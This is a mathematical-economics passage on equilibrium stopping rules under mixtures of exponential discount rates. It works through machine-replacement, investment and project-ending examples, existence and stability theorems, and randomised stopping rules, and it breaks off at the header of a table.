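The firm's preferred threshold also rises with upkeep. If the firm could bind its later selves to one threshold, it would choose about 12.7 when upkeep is 1, about 16.3 when upkeep is 12, and 17.1 when upkeep is 17.1. The patient owner's preference dominates when upkeep is low because replacement is then distant and matters mostly to that owner.

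That agreement does not make 17.1 an equilibrium, because a single self cannot move the threshold for everyone. Tan and colleagues give a system of conditions that does guarantee one. At every x,

min{½σ²x²V″ + μxV′ + c(x) − avg[r w(x; r)], K − V(x)} = 0,

and the agent stops exactly where V(x) = K. Here w(x; r) is the cost, discounted at rate r, of following the proposed rule, and V is the average of these costs. If V has a continuous slope and some regularity conditions hold, the rule is an equilibrium in the weak sense.

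Where the agent waits, the first expression must be zero and V must be below K. Where the agent stops, V equals K and the first expression reduces to c(x) − r̄K, which must not be negative, where r̄ is the average discount rate. With a single rate, avg[r w] equals rV and the system becomes the classical one. With several rates, avg[r w] also depends on how the total cost divides among them, so one cannot solve for V alone.

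### Investors who are replaced by later selves

Grenadier and Wang (2005), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, applied smooth pasting to an entrepreneur who can pay I for a project worth X, where X follows a geometric Brownian motion. The entrepreneur has quasi-hyperbolic preferences in a continuous-time form due to Harris and Laibson. New selves arrive randomly at a rate of λ per year. The current self discounts at rate ρ and applies a further factor β to every payoff received after the next self arrives.

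The chance that no new self has arrived by time t is e^(−λt). Averaging over arrivals therefore gives

βe^(−ρt) + (1 − β)e^(−(ρ+λ)t),

which is a two-rate mixture. With ρ = 0.08, λ = 0.1 and β = ½, it is the discount function of the firm with two owners. Let I = 100 and keep the same growth and volatility.

A consistent investor who discounts at 8 per cent invests when the project is worth α/(α − 1) × 100 = 200. The naive investor expects his later selves to use the same threshold. From today's standpoint, β reduces all their payoffs in the same proportion, so today's self would want them to behave like the consistent investor. If a new self arrives before he invests, the naive investor expects the option to be worth only half what it is worth to a consistent investor. He therefore invests earlier, when the project is worth 167.5.

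For the sophisticated investor, Grenadier and Wang first suppose that the number of selves is finite. The last self will never be replaced and invests at 200. The second-to-last self faces the same problem as the naive investor, but with correct beliefs, and invests at 167.5. The third-to-last invests at 166.9. Each earlier self has a lower threshold because its successors will invest sooner than it would like, which makes waiting less valuable.

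With endlessly many selves, Grenadier and Wang look for a threshold that is the current self's best choice when all later selves use it too. The answer is

X_S = I × ᾱ/(ᾱ − 1), where ᾱ = βα(ρ) + (1 − β)α(ρ + λ).

Here ᾱ = 2.5 and X_S = 166.7.

Grenadier and Wang regard existence as obvious in this case, since a self who invests receives X − I and counts only β(X − I) if a later self does so. One can also check the equilibrium conditions directly. Below the threshold, the value of waiting is

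(X_S − I) × avg[(x/X_S)^α(r)].

Each curve in this average is convex because α(r) > 1, so the average is convex too and lies above its tangent at X_S, the line x − I. Waiting is therefore better than investing below the threshold. At the threshold, waiting gains 3.3 a year in expected growth but loses 8.7 in interest on the payoff, and the gap widens at higher values, so investing is better there. Both results hold for every such mixture whose rates exceed μ, so this problem always has an equilibrium.

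Grenadier and Wang acknowledge that other equilibria may exist. Under its regularity conditions, the smooth-pasting theorem of Bayraktar and colleagues rules out equilibria with other thresholds, because only one threshold satisfies the smooth-pasting equation.

The order of the thresholds changes if the project pays a profit of X a year for ever instead of a lump sum:

| Investor | Invests when a lump-sum project is worth | Invests when yearly profit reaches |
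|---|---|---|
| Consistent, at 8 per cent | 200 | 12 |
| Naive | 167.5 | 17.5 |
| Sophisticated | 166.7 | 17.1 |

The factor β now also reduces the value of profits that later selves will receive, so the project is worth less to the investor who pays for it. Grenadier and Wang show that this effect outweighs the wish to act before later selves do. They suggest that developers who sell their buildings will build early, while those who keep them to rent out will be more cautious.

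Wei and Wei question the comparison with an investor who discounts at ρ, the rate the mixture approaches in the distant future. They argue for using the initial rate, here 13 per cent, as the benchmark. A consistent investor at that rate invests at 164.5 in the lump-sum case and 18.1 in the stream case. By this benchmark, the sophisticated investor invests slightly late in the lump-sum case and slightly early in the stream case, the reverse of Grenadier and Wang's conclusion.

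### When the candidate is an equilibrium

Investing for a stream of profit is the same problem as replacing the machine, with the profit lost by waiting in place of the upkeep, so the sophisticated threshold is 17.1 in both. Grenadier and Wang note that an equilibrium may not exist here, and they restrict the parameters. Investing at the threshold must be worth more to the current self than leaving the investment to a later self, which requires a threshold above (ρ + λ − μ)I, which is 16 in the example.

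Tan and colleagues found the exact condition. For any mixture whose rates all exceed μ and satisfy some conditions on their averages, the averaged smooth-pasting equation has one solution, x*. Suppose also that α(r)[α(r) − 1][K − L(x*; r)] increases with r. Then x* solves the equilibrium system if and only if two inequalities hold:

- **Delay:** c(x*) ≥ r̄K.
- **Curvature:** avg{α(r)[α(r) − 1][K − L(x*; r)]} + x*² avg[L″(x*; r)] ≤ 0.

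The delay inequality compares the cost and benefit of a short wait at the threshold. Waiting costs c(x*) a year in upkeep and saves interest on K at the initial discount rate, r̄. If the saving is larger, the self at x* will not stop.

The left side of the curvature inequality equals x*²V″ just below the threshold. V has zero slope at x*, so if it curves upwards there, it exceeds K at slightly lower values of x. The selves at those values would rather pay K than follow the rule and wait.

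The two inequalities in fact always hold or fail together. Just below the threshold, the first expression in the equilibrium system is zero. At x* itself, V′ = 0 and every w equals K, which leaves

½σ²x*²V″ = r̄K − c(x*).

So V curves upwards below the threshold exactly when a short delay at the threshold is profitable.

Under exponential discounting, smooth pasting ensures that both inequalities hold. It sets α[K − L(x*)] equal to −x*L′(x*), which is negative because the cost of never stopping increases with x. Multiplying by α − 1 keeps it negative, and L″ is not positive because L is concave. In the original machine problem, the delay inequality is 12 ≥ 8.

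With a mixture, smooth pasting implies only that the average of α(r)[K − L(x*; r)] is negative. An impatient owner discounts future upkeep heavily, so K − L(x*; r) can be positive for that owner. The curvature inequality multiplies each owner's term by α(r) − 1, which is larger for impatient owners, so the new average can be positive. In the table, one owner's rate stays at 8 per cent while the other's increases.

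| Second owner's rate | Candidate threshold | Interest saved by delay, r̄K | Equilibrium? | Grenadier and Wang's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 17.1 | 13 | Yes | 16 |
| 32% | 22.5 | 20 | Yes | 30 |
| 72% | 33.6 | 40 | No | 70 |

In the last row, the firm waits at the threshold because waiting costs 33.6 a year in upkeep but saves 40 in interest. When upkeep is 30, following the rule costs about 101.3, so the firm would rather pay 100 immediately. Tan and colleagues prove that if upkeep has no tendency to grow and the candidate fails, no other stationary pure rule works.

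The middle row shows that Grenadier and Wang's restriction is stronger than necessary. It requires that, at the threshold, never stopping costs more than K even for the more impatient owner. This makes every term in the curvature inequality negative, but an equilibrium only requires their average to be negative.

With rates of 8 and 72 per cent, the lump-sum investor does have an equilibrium threshold, at 133.3. The investor receives X_S − I on investing, whatever the discount rate, so every rate contributes a convex curve. In the machine problem, K − L(x*; r) can be negative for one owner and positive for the other, in which case their curves bend in opposite directions.

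Tan and colleagues need the assumption that the terms increase with r only to prove that the inequalities are sufficient. At a point x below the threshold x*, each owner's term is multiplied by (x/x*)^α(r), which shrinks fastest for the most impatient owners as x falls. If the terms increase with r, any positive terms belong to these owners and so shrink fastest. If the curvature is correct at the threshold, it is therefore correct everywhere below it, and V rises to K without exceeding it.

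Wei and Wei find the same condition in a related problem, where a firm gradually adds capacity it cannot later remove. They compare discount functions with the same initial rate and show that the condition is harder to meet the more strongly impatience decreases. The failure is therefore an effect of decreasing impatience itself and not only of a high initial rate.

### Stopping only at random moments

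Luo and Yu apply their method of random stopping moments, known as *penalisation*, to the lump-sum problem. Let k be the average number of such moments in a year. For the investor with rates of 8 and 18 per cent, their formula gives these thresholds:

| Average frequency of chances to invest | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 145.1 |
| Once a month | 159.9 |
| Once a day | 165.4 |
| In the limit | 166.7 |

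An investor who may have to wait for another chance accepts a lower value. As chances become more frequent, the threshold approaches the one Grenadier and Wang found.

Luo and Yu's general convergence theorem assumes that the equations for the problem with random moments have a solution for every large k. The growth bounds must be the same for every k and must cover some of the solutions' derivatives.

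They also prove, without assuming convergence, that the equilibrium system has a solution. It is enough that, on any bounded region, the values stay within fixed limits and do not vary more and more sharply as k grows. Some subsequence then always converges, though other subsequences may lead to other equilibria.

Convergence holds only on bounded regions. In the investment example, the error grows without limit as the project's value rises, even when k is large.

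Luo and Yu note that their analysis also works with running payoffs, so it can apply to the machine. Their stopping rules may depend on the date as well as the state. But if a cost problem has no stationary equilibrium, solutions that depend only on the state cannot satisfy all the theorem's assumptions, because if they did, their limit would be a stationary equilibrium.

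## How changing only the discount function removes the equilibrium

For a firm with discount rates of 8 and 72 per cent, smooth pasting gave a replacement threshold that was not an equilibrium. If the running cost has no tendency to grow, no other stationary pure rule is an equilibrium either. Tan and colleagues prove this with two bounds on the lowest state at which an equilibrium rule could stop. The bounds are always compatible under exponential discounting, but they can contradict each other under a mixture of exponentials.

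### Ending a costly project

Suppose a project costs X a year to run, and its owner can end it at any time by paying K. This is the machine problem without growth: X follows a geometric Brownian motion with μ = 0, so its expected future level always equals its current level. The owner wants to minimise

E[∫₀^τ δ(s)X_s ds + δ(τ)K].

The discount function is a mixture of exponentials. As before, avg means the weighted average over its rates, and r̄ = avg[r] is the rate at which the owner discounts the immediate future. For each rate r, the exponent in the classical formula is

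α(r) = ½[1 + √(1 + 8r/σ²)],

and running the project forever from a cost of x costs x/r. The smooth-pasting equation now has an explicit solution:

x* = K × avg[α(r)] / avg[(α(r) − 1)/r].

The delay and curvature inequalities of the general problem reduce to a single one. "End the project once its running cost reaches x*" is an equilibrium if and only if x* ≥ r̄K, or equivalently

avg[α(r)] ≥ r̄ × avg[(α(r) − 1)/r].

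With a single rate, x* is rK multiplied by α/(α − 1), which is always more than rK, so the inequality holds.

### Two bounds on the lowest stopping point

Take any equilibrium in the weak sense, with stopping region S, and let V(x) be the expected cost of following it from x. The region may be an interval or something more complicated. V(x) can't exceed K in any state, because a self facing a higher cost would simply pay K. This already rules out never stopping, which costs x × avg[1/r] and so exceeds K when x is large. S therefore has a lowest point, b. (If b is only a limit of stopping states, the process reaches one of them immediately, so the project still ends at b.)

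**b is at least r̄K.** Suppose the rule ends the project at some x below r̄K, and the self there waits for a short time ε instead. The wait adds about xε in running costs. Afterwards, the rule costs at most K by the valuation of the self who then decides. Today's self discounts this cost over the extra time ε, which saves about r̄Kε. The total is therefore at most

K + (x − r̄K)ε,

apart from terms that are much smaller than ε. Since x is below r̄K, the self gains at a positive rate by waiting, and the rule is not a weak equilibrium.

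At x, the rule costs exactly K at every discount rate, but a moment later the cost could vary with the rate. The estimate of the saving also requires these costs to stay close to K after a short wait. The costs do stay close, because Tan and colleagues prove that the cost at each rate changes continuously with the state.

**b is at most x\*.** Below b, the owner waits until the running cost reaches b, so

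V(x) = x × avg[1/r] + avg[(K − b/r)(x/b)^α(r)].

V equals K at b and can't exceed K below it, so its slope just below b can't be negative. That slope is

(1/b){K × avg[α(r)] − b × avg[(α(r) − 1)/r]},

which is non-negative only if b ≤ x*. If b were higher, a self just below b would face a cost above K and would rather end the project than wait.

An equilibrium must therefore have a lowest stopping point between r̄K and x*. If x* is less than r̄K, there is no such point and no equilibrium. This argument covers every stationary pure rule, including rules without a threshold. It does not cover randomised rules, and *Local time pushed mixed stopping and smooth fit for time-inconsistent stopping problems* finds a randomised equilibrium whenever x* is less than r̄K.

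When the inequality holds, x* is the only value of b that works, although the bounds seem to allow a range. If b were below x*, V would rise to K with a positive slope and could not go above K afterwards. Because of this kink, the self at b would gain by waiting briefly. Bayraktar and colleagues point out that Tan and colleagues had not settled whether every equilibrium must satisfy smooth pasting, and prove that it must for smooth, non-negative rewards. The kink argument gives the same answer for the lowest stopping point here.

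### Six discount functions for one project

Let K = 1 and let the volatility be 20 per cent, so that α(r) = ½[1 + √(1 + 200r)]. Only the discount function varies in the table. Where the table lists two rates, they have equal weights.

| Discount rates | Smooth-pasting threshold, x* | Lower bound, r̄K | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.093 | 0.050 | Yes |
| 30% | 0.388 | 0.300 | Yes |
| 55% | 0.665 | 0.550 | Yes |
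| 5% and 25% | 0.176 | 0.150 | Yes |
| 5% and 36.4% | 0.207 | 0.207 | Just |
| 5% and 55% | 0.249 | 0.300 | No |

For the rates of 5 and 25 per cent, the averages are

avg[α(r)] = ½(2.158 + 4.071) = 3.115 and avg[(α(r) − 1)/r] = ½(23.17 + 12.28) = 17.72,

which give x* = 3.115/17.72 ≈ 0.176. At this threshold, a year's delay costs 0.176 in running costs and saves interest of only 0.15 on K, so the self there stops.

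With 55 per cent in place of 25, the averages are 3.963 and 15.92, and x* rises to 0.249. But the interest saved rises to 0.30, so the self at 0.249 would rather wait. Raising the threshold to 0.30 removes that reason to wait, but at a running cost of 0.25 the owner would then rather pay 1 immediately, because waiting until the running cost reaches 0.30 costs 1.12. If the lowest stopping point lies between 0.249 and 0.30, the self there wants to wait and the selves just below it want to stop.

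Suppose two partners own the project, one with a discount rate of 5 per cent and the other with a rate of 55 per cent, and they average their valuations. Either partner alone would have an optimal threshold, and so would a single owner who always discounted at their average rate of 30 per cent. The partnership has no equilibrium, although the project, the payment and the volatility are the same in every case.

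As the higher rate increases from 5 per cent, the equilibrium disappears at about 36.4 per cent. The lower bound rises in proportion to the higher rate, but when that rate is large, x* rises only with its square root, because α(r) does. Tan and colleagues use this difference to show that, for any lower rate and any weights, there is no equilibrium once the higher rate is large enough.

### A short delay and a long one

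The conflict is easiest to see if the running cost never changes. Suppose it stays at 0.2 a year, and the partners with rates of 5 and 55 per cent compare dates for ending the project:

| End the project | Total cost, valued today |
|---|---|
| Now | 1.000 |
| In one year | 0.939 |
| In two years | 0.930 |
| In five years | 1.034 |
| Never | 2.182 |

They want to wait about two years before ending it. As with the leaking tap, neither "end it now" nor "never end it" is an equilibrium.

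For a constant running cost x, a short delay is better than ending the project now if x is below r̄K, and never ending it is worse than ending it now if x is above K/avg[1/r]. With a single rate, both limits equal rK, so whenever a short delay is better than ending now, never ending is better still. With two or more rates, avg[1/r] is greater than 1/r̄, so the second limit is lower than the first. For the two partners, neither ending now nor never ending is an equilibrium when the running cost is between 0.092 and 0.30.

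The limits separate because the partners discount the two consequences of ending the project differently. Ending it at date t means paying K, which they discount by δ(t). It also saves every later running cost, and those savings are worth X_t × D(t) today, where

D(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ δ(s) ds.

With exponential discounting, D(t) is just δ(t)/r, so the savings and the burden of paying K lose value at the same rate as the date gets later. With a mixture, D(t) puts more weight on low rates than δ(t) does, because the distant running costs matter mostly to the patient partner. In the example, D(t) initially puts 92 per cent of its weight on the 5 per cent rate, so at first the savings lose value at only 9.2 per cent a year, while the burden of paying K shrinks at 30 per cent.

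A short delay is attractive because the high initial rate applies to K, but a long delay is unattractive because low rates apply to most of its running costs. When the running cost fluctuates, a threshold rule can sometimes be an equilibrium despite this conflict, since the selves facing low costs wait in the hope that the cost will stay low. The inequality x* ≥ r̄K determines whether the fluctuations are large enough for this.

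### How different the rates can be

The inequality has a simpler form that makes the role of the spread in rates visible. Write m(r) for (α(r) − 1)/r. Then α(r) = 1 + r × m(r), and an equilibrium exists if and only if

avg[r] × avg[m(r)] − avg[r × m(r)] ≤ 1.

The left side is minus the covariance between r and m(r). It is zero for a single rate. It is positive for a true mixture because m(r) falls as r rises, and it tends to grow as the rates move apart. With a weight of λ on a lower rate r₁ and 1 − λ on a higher rate r₂, the condition becomes

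λ(1 − λ)(r₂ − r₁)[m(r₁) − m(r₂)] ≤ 1.

The left side is 0.54 for the equal mixture of 5 and 25 per cent and 1.81 for the equal mixture of 5 and 55 per cent.

The weights affect whether an equilibrium exists only through λ(1 − λ), which is largest when they are equal. With rates of 5 and 55 per cent, there is no equilibrium when the patient partner's weight is between about 17 and 83 per cent. There is one at 0.116 when the patient partner has a weight of 90 per cent, and one at 0.534 when the impatient partner does. Raising the patient partner's weight can therefore remove the firm's equilibrium, and raising it further can restore one.

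Higher volatility reduces m(r) and the differences between its values at different rates. At a volatility of 30 per cent, the equal mixture of 5 and 55 per cent has an equilibrium threshold of 0.302, just above the lower bound. The equal mixture of 5 and 25 per cent has no equilibrium when volatility falls below about 13 per cent. Every true mixture of two positive rates has no equilibrium if volatility is low enough, which is consistent with the example with a constant running cost.

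Some familiar discount functions satisfy the inequality over a whole range of parameters. Tan and colleagues show this for generalised hyperbolic discounting, δ(t) = 1/(1 + γt)^k, if k > 1 and the initial rate kγ is at most σ²/2. The requirement k > 1 keeps the cost of running the project forever finite. The rest of the proof uses the fact that α(r) is concave in r and equals 1 at r = 0, so that it lies below its tangent there:

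α(r) − 1 ≤ 2r/σ².

Then avg[(α(r) − 1)/r] is at most 2/σ². Since r̄ = kγ is at most σ²/2, the product of r̄ and this average is at most 1, while avg[α(r)] is always greater than 1.

The same proof works for any mixture with an initial rate of at most σ²/2 and a finite cost of running forever, but at a volatility of 20 per cent this limits the initial rate to 2 per cent. Equilibria often exist well above that limit. With k = 2 and γ = 0.05, the initial rate is 10 per cent, and the threshold of 0.132 is an equilibrium because it exceeds 0.10. With k still 2, the inequality holds until the initial rate reaches about 40 per cent. In this problem, an equilibrium therefore exists under hyperbolic discounting for many ordinary parameter values, and only fairly strong initial impatience removes it.

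### Why the existence theorem does not apply

Every discount function in this problem is log-subadditive, which is the property that guaranteed an equilibrium for bounded, non-negative rewards in discrete time. For two rates, one line of algebra shows it:

δ(s + t) − δ(s)δ(t) = λ(1 − λ)(e^(−r₁s) − e^(−r₂s))(e^(−r₁t) − e^(−r₂t)).

Both brackets are non-negative when r₁ is the lower rate, so the whole expression is too. With rates of 5 and 55 per cent, for example, δ(1)δ(1) is 0.584 and δ(2) is 0.619.

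The nonexistence result is consistent with the theorem because the owner minimises costs and the proof uses the weak definition of equilibrium. Neither difference alone would rule out an equilibrium. Under the mild definition, the trivial rule "end the project at any running cost" is an equilibrium here as well. With non-negative rewards instead of costs, the theorem of Bayraktar and colleagues guarantees a weak equilibrium under their regularity conditions.

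The proof relies on an inequality between an earlier and a later self's valuations, and costs reverse it, as they do in discrete time. Suppose the partners' running cost will be 1 next year and the project will never end. Next year's self values the cost from then on at 10.9. Discounting this by δ(1) gives 8.3, but today's self values the same future cost at 10.0. An earlier self can therefore object to a delay that a later self considers worthwhile.

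As a result, the proof's route to a weak equilibrium is no longer available. In the partners' project, "end it at 0.10 or above" and "end it at 0.20 or above" are both mild equilibria, but the selves disagree about which is better, which could not happen with rewards:

| Running cost now | Cost if the threshold is 0.10 | Cost if the threshold is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.441 | 0.470 |
| 0.15 | 1.000 | 0.891 |

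No mild equilibrium is best for every self here. The proof for rewards starts from such an optimal mild equilibrium, so it does not apply to this problem. When the running cost starts low, only the lowest stopping point matters. Selves with a running cost near zero want that point to be about 0.093, the patient partner's own threshold, because the payment is so distant that only the patient partner gives it much weight. Selves whose running cost is closer to the stopping point want it to be higher.

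### Small changes to a problem

The loss of the equilibrium at 36.4 per cent raises the broader question of how equilibria respond to small changes in a problem. Bayraktar, Wang and Zhou (2022) studied this in discrete time in *Stability of Equilibria in Time-inconsistent Stopping Problems*. They keep a log-subadditive discount function fixed, slightly change the rewards (which are bounded and non-negative) or the laws of motion, and study the effect on the value of the best equilibrium.

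One of the paper's examples has only three states. Suppose the price of an asset is certain to rise from 0.5 today to 1 next year and 2 the year after, where it stays. The owner's discount function has δ(1) = 1/2 and δ(2) = 1/3. Next year's self will be indifferent between selling for 1 and waiting a year for 2, which will then also be worth 1. Under the paper's definition, an indifferent self may do either. If next year's self waits, today's self waits too, because receiving 2 in two years is worth 0.667 today, more than the 0.5 from selling now.

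If next year's price rises to 1.01 and today's to 0.515, next year's self strictly prefers to sell. Waiting today is then worth only 0.505, so today's self sells for 0.515. The best equilibrium value today has fallen from 0.667 to 0.515, although no price has fallen. As the two increases shrink towards zero, this value approaches 0.5, not 0.667. A very small change in the chance that the price reaches 2 has a similar effect.

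Exponential discounting prevents such jumps because if next year's self is indifferent between two plans, today's self is too. In the example, however, today's self cares a great deal how the tie is broken.

The best equilibrium value can jump up in the limit, but not down. If the rewards and laws of motion of a sequence of problems converge to those of a limiting problem, the best equilibrium value in the limiting problem is at least as high as the limit of the other values, a property called upper semicontinuity. One reason is that a stopping region that is an equilibrium in problems arbitrarily close to the limit is also an equilibrium in the limit. The result requires the probability of every set of next states to converge. Bayraktar, Wang and Zhou give an example where the value jumps down under a weaker form of convergence.

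Approximate equilibria remove the jump. In the example with raised prices, if selves tolerate a loss of 0.01, next year's self can still wait, and today's self gets 0.667 again. In general, the best value over approximate equilibria converges to the correct limit if the change in the problem shrinks to zero first and the tolerance is reduced afterward. Taking the limits in the opposite order can give the wrong answer, because it brings back exact equilibria in the changed problems.

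The convergence must also be uniform across states. In another of their examples, a process moves along an infinite line of states that each pay 1. Each period, it is equally likely to move to the next state on the line or to a final state that pays 2.99. The discount function is 1/(1 + t). Waiting for the final state is worth about 1.155, so every self on the line waits. But if the next self on the line will stop, waiting one period is worth only 0.9975, which is less than the 1 from stopping now.

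If the line has a dead end, the self there stops, so the self just before it stops too, and so on back to the start. The value at the start falls to 1 however far away the dead end is. Tolerating losses of less than 0.0025 does not change this. Moving the dead end further away leaves more of the early states unchanged, but at the dead end the problem always differs sharply from the one with no dead end.

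Bayraktar, Wang and Zhou (2022), in *Stability of Time-inconsistent Stopping for One-dimensional Diffusion*, obtain much the same results for mild equilibria in diffusions. They vary the drift, the volatility and the reward but keep the discount function fixed, and assume that it is a mixture of exponentials. In their example with a Brownian motion and hyperbolic discounting, we can set the discount function to 1/(1 + t) and let the reward have its maximum of 1 at a point b. The reward at a point a, one unit below b, is 0.344, which is exactly the value of waiting for b. With no drift, the best equilibrium stops only at b.

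A slight downward drift makes waiting at *a* worth less than 0.344, so the self there stops. For a self one unit below *a*, waiting for *b* was worth 0.157 before the change. Once the self at *a* stops, waiting is worth only about 0.119, and this drop remains as the drift shrinks towards zero. A tolerance for small losses again restores the higher value.

Replacing continuous time with short steps can have the same effect as a small change in the problem. *Binomial-tree approximation for time-inconsistent stopping* (Bayraktar, Wang and Zhou, 2024) replaces a diffusion with a process that moves up or down one small step in each short period. For time-consistent problems, the value on such a tree approaches the continuous-time value under standard assumptions as the steps shrink. With other mixtures of exponentials as the discount function, the best equilibrium value on the tree can stay below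 the best mild equilibrium value in continuous time, but it can't exceed that value in the limit. Including approximate equilibria closes the gap, so a numerical calculation that searches only for exact equilibria may understate the value.

(Christensen and Lindensjö use "stability" in a different sense in *Time-inconsistent stopping, myopic adjustment & equilibrium stability* (2019). An equilibrium is stable there if selves who start from a nearby rule and keep adjusting it return to the equilibrium.)

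None of these theorems explains why the partners no longer have an equilibrium. The theorems keep the discount function fixed, but in the project problem only the discount function changes. They also deal with non-negative rewards, for which an equilibrium of the relevant kind always exists and only its value can jump, whereas in the project problem weak equilibria disappear.

Both kinds of change involve a tie between stopping and waiting. When the higher rate is about 36.4 per cent, x* equals r̄K, and the self at the threshold is indifferent, to first order, between stopping and a short delay. The threshold is still an equilibrium at that rate. If the rate rises slightly, the delay becomes profitable, and no other pure rule is an equilibrium.

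But the incentive to depart from the threshold grows gradually as the higher rate rises. If that rate is 38 per cent, x* is 0.211 and the lower bound is 0.215, so the self at the threshold gains from a short delay at a rate of only 0.004 a year. Selves below the threshold could save at most about 0.00004 by paying K = 1 at once instead of waiting. At 55 per cent, the gain from delay is 0.051 a year and the maximum saving is 0.02. An owner who ignored gains of 2 per cent of K would have little reason to abandon the smooth-pasting threshold even at 55 per cent.

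## Randomised stopping as a remedy in the project problem

The partners with discount rates of 5 and 55 per cent have no pure equilibrium rule for ending their project. Tan and colleagues thought randomised rules might not help either. Bodnariu, Christensen and Lindensjö proved in *Local time pushed mixed stopping and smooth fit for time-inconsistent stopping problems* (2022) that the project problem with two discount rates always has an equilibrium if the owner may randomise in a suitable way.

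Randomising helps only when the selves disagree, so an exponential discounter would gain nothing from it. For such a discounter, a pure rule can match the best value that any randomised rule achieves, as Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*.

### An alarm that rings at random

In discrete time, a self can randomise by tossing a biased coin each period. This doesn't work in continuous time, because an owner who tossed the same coin at every instant would stop at once. Christensen and Lindensjö (2020), in *On time-inconsistent stopping problems and mixed strategy stopping times*, instead use a *stopping rate* q(x), which can vary with the state x. If the owner has not yet stopped, the chance of stopping in the next short time dt is q(x)dt. At a constant rate of 0.95 a year, the owner stops within a year with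 probability 0.61.

The simplest case is a project whose running cost stays at 0.2 a year. Neither "end it now" nor "never end it" is an equilibrium for the partners. Suppose instead that they pay K = 1 when an alarm with a constant rate q rings. At a discount rate of r, the expected cost is

(0.2 + q)/(r + q).

With q = 0.325, this is 1.4 for the patient partner and 0.6 for the impatient one. The average is exactly 1, the cost of ending the project now, so each self is indifferent between ending it and waiting. Each self would prefer to wait if the rate were higher, and to end the project at once if it were lower. The partners wait a little over three years on average.

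### The rate when the running cost fluctuates

Now let the running cost x follow a geometric Brownian motion again, with no growth and a volatility of 20 per cent. Suppose the owner randomises when x lies in some interval, and let w(x; r) be the expected cost of following the rule at discount rate r. Two equations hold throughout the interval:

avg[w(x; r)] = K and avg[r w(x; r)] = x.

The first condition makes the self indifferent between paying now and waiting for the alarm. The second balances the two effects of a short wait, which adds running costs at a rate of x a year and reduces today's value of all later costs at a rate of avg[r w]. There are no other effects because the average cost is K everywhere in the interval.

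With two discount rates, these two equations determine both unknown costs. For the partners, w₁ + w₂ = 2 and 0.05w₁ + 0.55w₂ = 2x, so

w₁ = 2.2 − 4x for the patient partner and w₂ = 4x − 0.2 for the impatient one.

The stopping rate follows from either partner's cost. During a short wait, running costs, discounting and the chance that the alarm rings must cancel out:

x − r w + q(x)(K − w) = 0.

Fluctuations in x add no further term, because each w is a straight line in x and x has no tendency to rise or fall. Solving for the rate gives the same answer for both partners:

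q(x) = (0.3x − 0.0275)/(0.3 − x).

For weights λ and 1 − λ on the rates r₁ and r₂, the general formula is

q(x) = {[λr₂ + (1 − λ)r₁]x − r₁r₂K}/(r̄K − x).

Volatility does not appear in it. At x = 0.2 the formula gives 0.325, as it did for the constant running cost.

The denominator also fixes the upper end of the interval. The rate grows without bound as x approaches r̄K, which is 0.30 here, so the alarm rings by the time x reaches that level. Above 0.30, a short delay no longer benefits the owner, who ends the project at once.

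| Running cost | Stopping rate per year | Patient partner's expected cost | Impatient partner's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.207 | 0.37 | 1.37 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.29 | 5.95 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.30 | Certain to stop | 1.00 | 1.00 |

### A push at a single point

The lower end of the interval is harder to find. The owner waits below it, and the partners' cost curves have the same form there as in the pure problem. A finite stopping rate acts only as time passes, so it cannot put a kink in either curve, and each curve must join its straight line smoothly at the lower end. This requires the interval to start at 0.171 for the patient partner but at 0.111 for the impatient one. A stopping rate alone is therefore not enough for this problem, as Christensen and Schultz (2024) also note in *On the existence of Markovian randomized equilibria in Dynkin games*.

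Bodnariu and colleagues therefore add an extra chance of stopping at the lower end itself. An ordinary stopping rate there would have no effect, because the running cost is at exactly that point for zero total time.

*Local time* is another measure of how much a path lingers at a level. It is the time the path spends within a distance d of the level, multiplied by the yearly variance of the path's movements there and divided by 2d, in the limit as d shrinks to zero. It increases only when the path is at the level. A path that starts at the level builds up local time of h on average before it first reaches a small distance h on either side.

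A *push* of κ means the alarm rings at rate κ per unit of local time, so the chance of stopping while the running cost moves a distance h away is about κh.

The push allows each partner's curve to have a kink, provided that the average of the two curves has none. Write x_L for the lower end. Smooth pasting requires the average cost to have zero slope there, which gives

avg[α(r)w(x_L; r)] = x_L × avg[(α(r) − 1)/r].

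For the partners this becomes 1.797 + 7.219x_L = 15.918x_L, so x_L ≈ 0.207.

The size of the push follows from the kinks. Just below 0.207, the patient partner's expected cost has a slope of −8.82, and just above it the slope is −4. When the running cost moves a distance h to either side, this change of slope, D = 4.82, raises the patient partner's expected cost by ½Dh on average. The push changes it by κh(K − w). These two effects must cancel, so

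κ = D/[2(w − K)] = 4.82/(2 × 0.373) ≈ 6.5.

The impatient partner's slope falls from 8.82 to 4 and gives the same κ.

Suppose the running cost is at 0.207. It takes about five hours on average to move 0.001 in either direction. In that time the push ends the project with probability 0.65 per cent, and the ordinary rate adds only about 0.01 per cent.

The full rule is to continue while the running cost is below 0.207, randomise between 0.207 and 0.30, with a push at 0.207, and stop at 0.30 or above.

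### The four conditions

Bodnariu and colleagues consider rules that combine a region where the owner stops for certain, a stopping rate elsewhere and pushes at finitely many points. They use the version of weak equilibrium in which a self may switch to any other rule in this class until the process has moved a small distance.

Their verification theorem covers mixtures of exponentials in general, and rules that randomise between two thresholds. If the expected cost is smooth enough, four conditions guarantee an equilibrium. For the project, with V(x) as the average expected cost, they are:

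- **Waiting:** V(x) ≤ K below the lower threshold.
- **Indifference:** V(x) = K between the thresholds.
- **Stopping:** x ≥ r̄K from the upper threshold upwards.
- **Smooth pasting:** V has zero slope at the lower threshold.

The partners' rule meets the last three conditions by construction. It also meets the first, because V curves downwards below 0.207 and levels off as it reaches 1, with zero slope and curvature at 0.207. By contrast, V curved upwards just below the pure threshold of 0.249.

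The same construction works for every two-rate mixture without a pure equilibrium. When x* ≥ r̄K, the pure smooth-pasting threshold remains an equilibrium even if selves can deviate by randomising. A pure or randomised equilibrium therefore exists for any two rates and any weights. In the paper's example, K is 3, σ² is 0.2 and the equally weighted rates are 20 and 200 per cent. The owner randomises between 2.73 and 3.30. If the higher rate is lowered to 80 per cent, a pure threshold of 2.02 is an equilibrium.

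The randomised rule also grows continuously out of the pure one. In the table, the patient partner's rate stays at 5 per cent.

| Impatient partner's rate | Randomise from | Stop for certain from | Stopping rate at the lower end | Push at the lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
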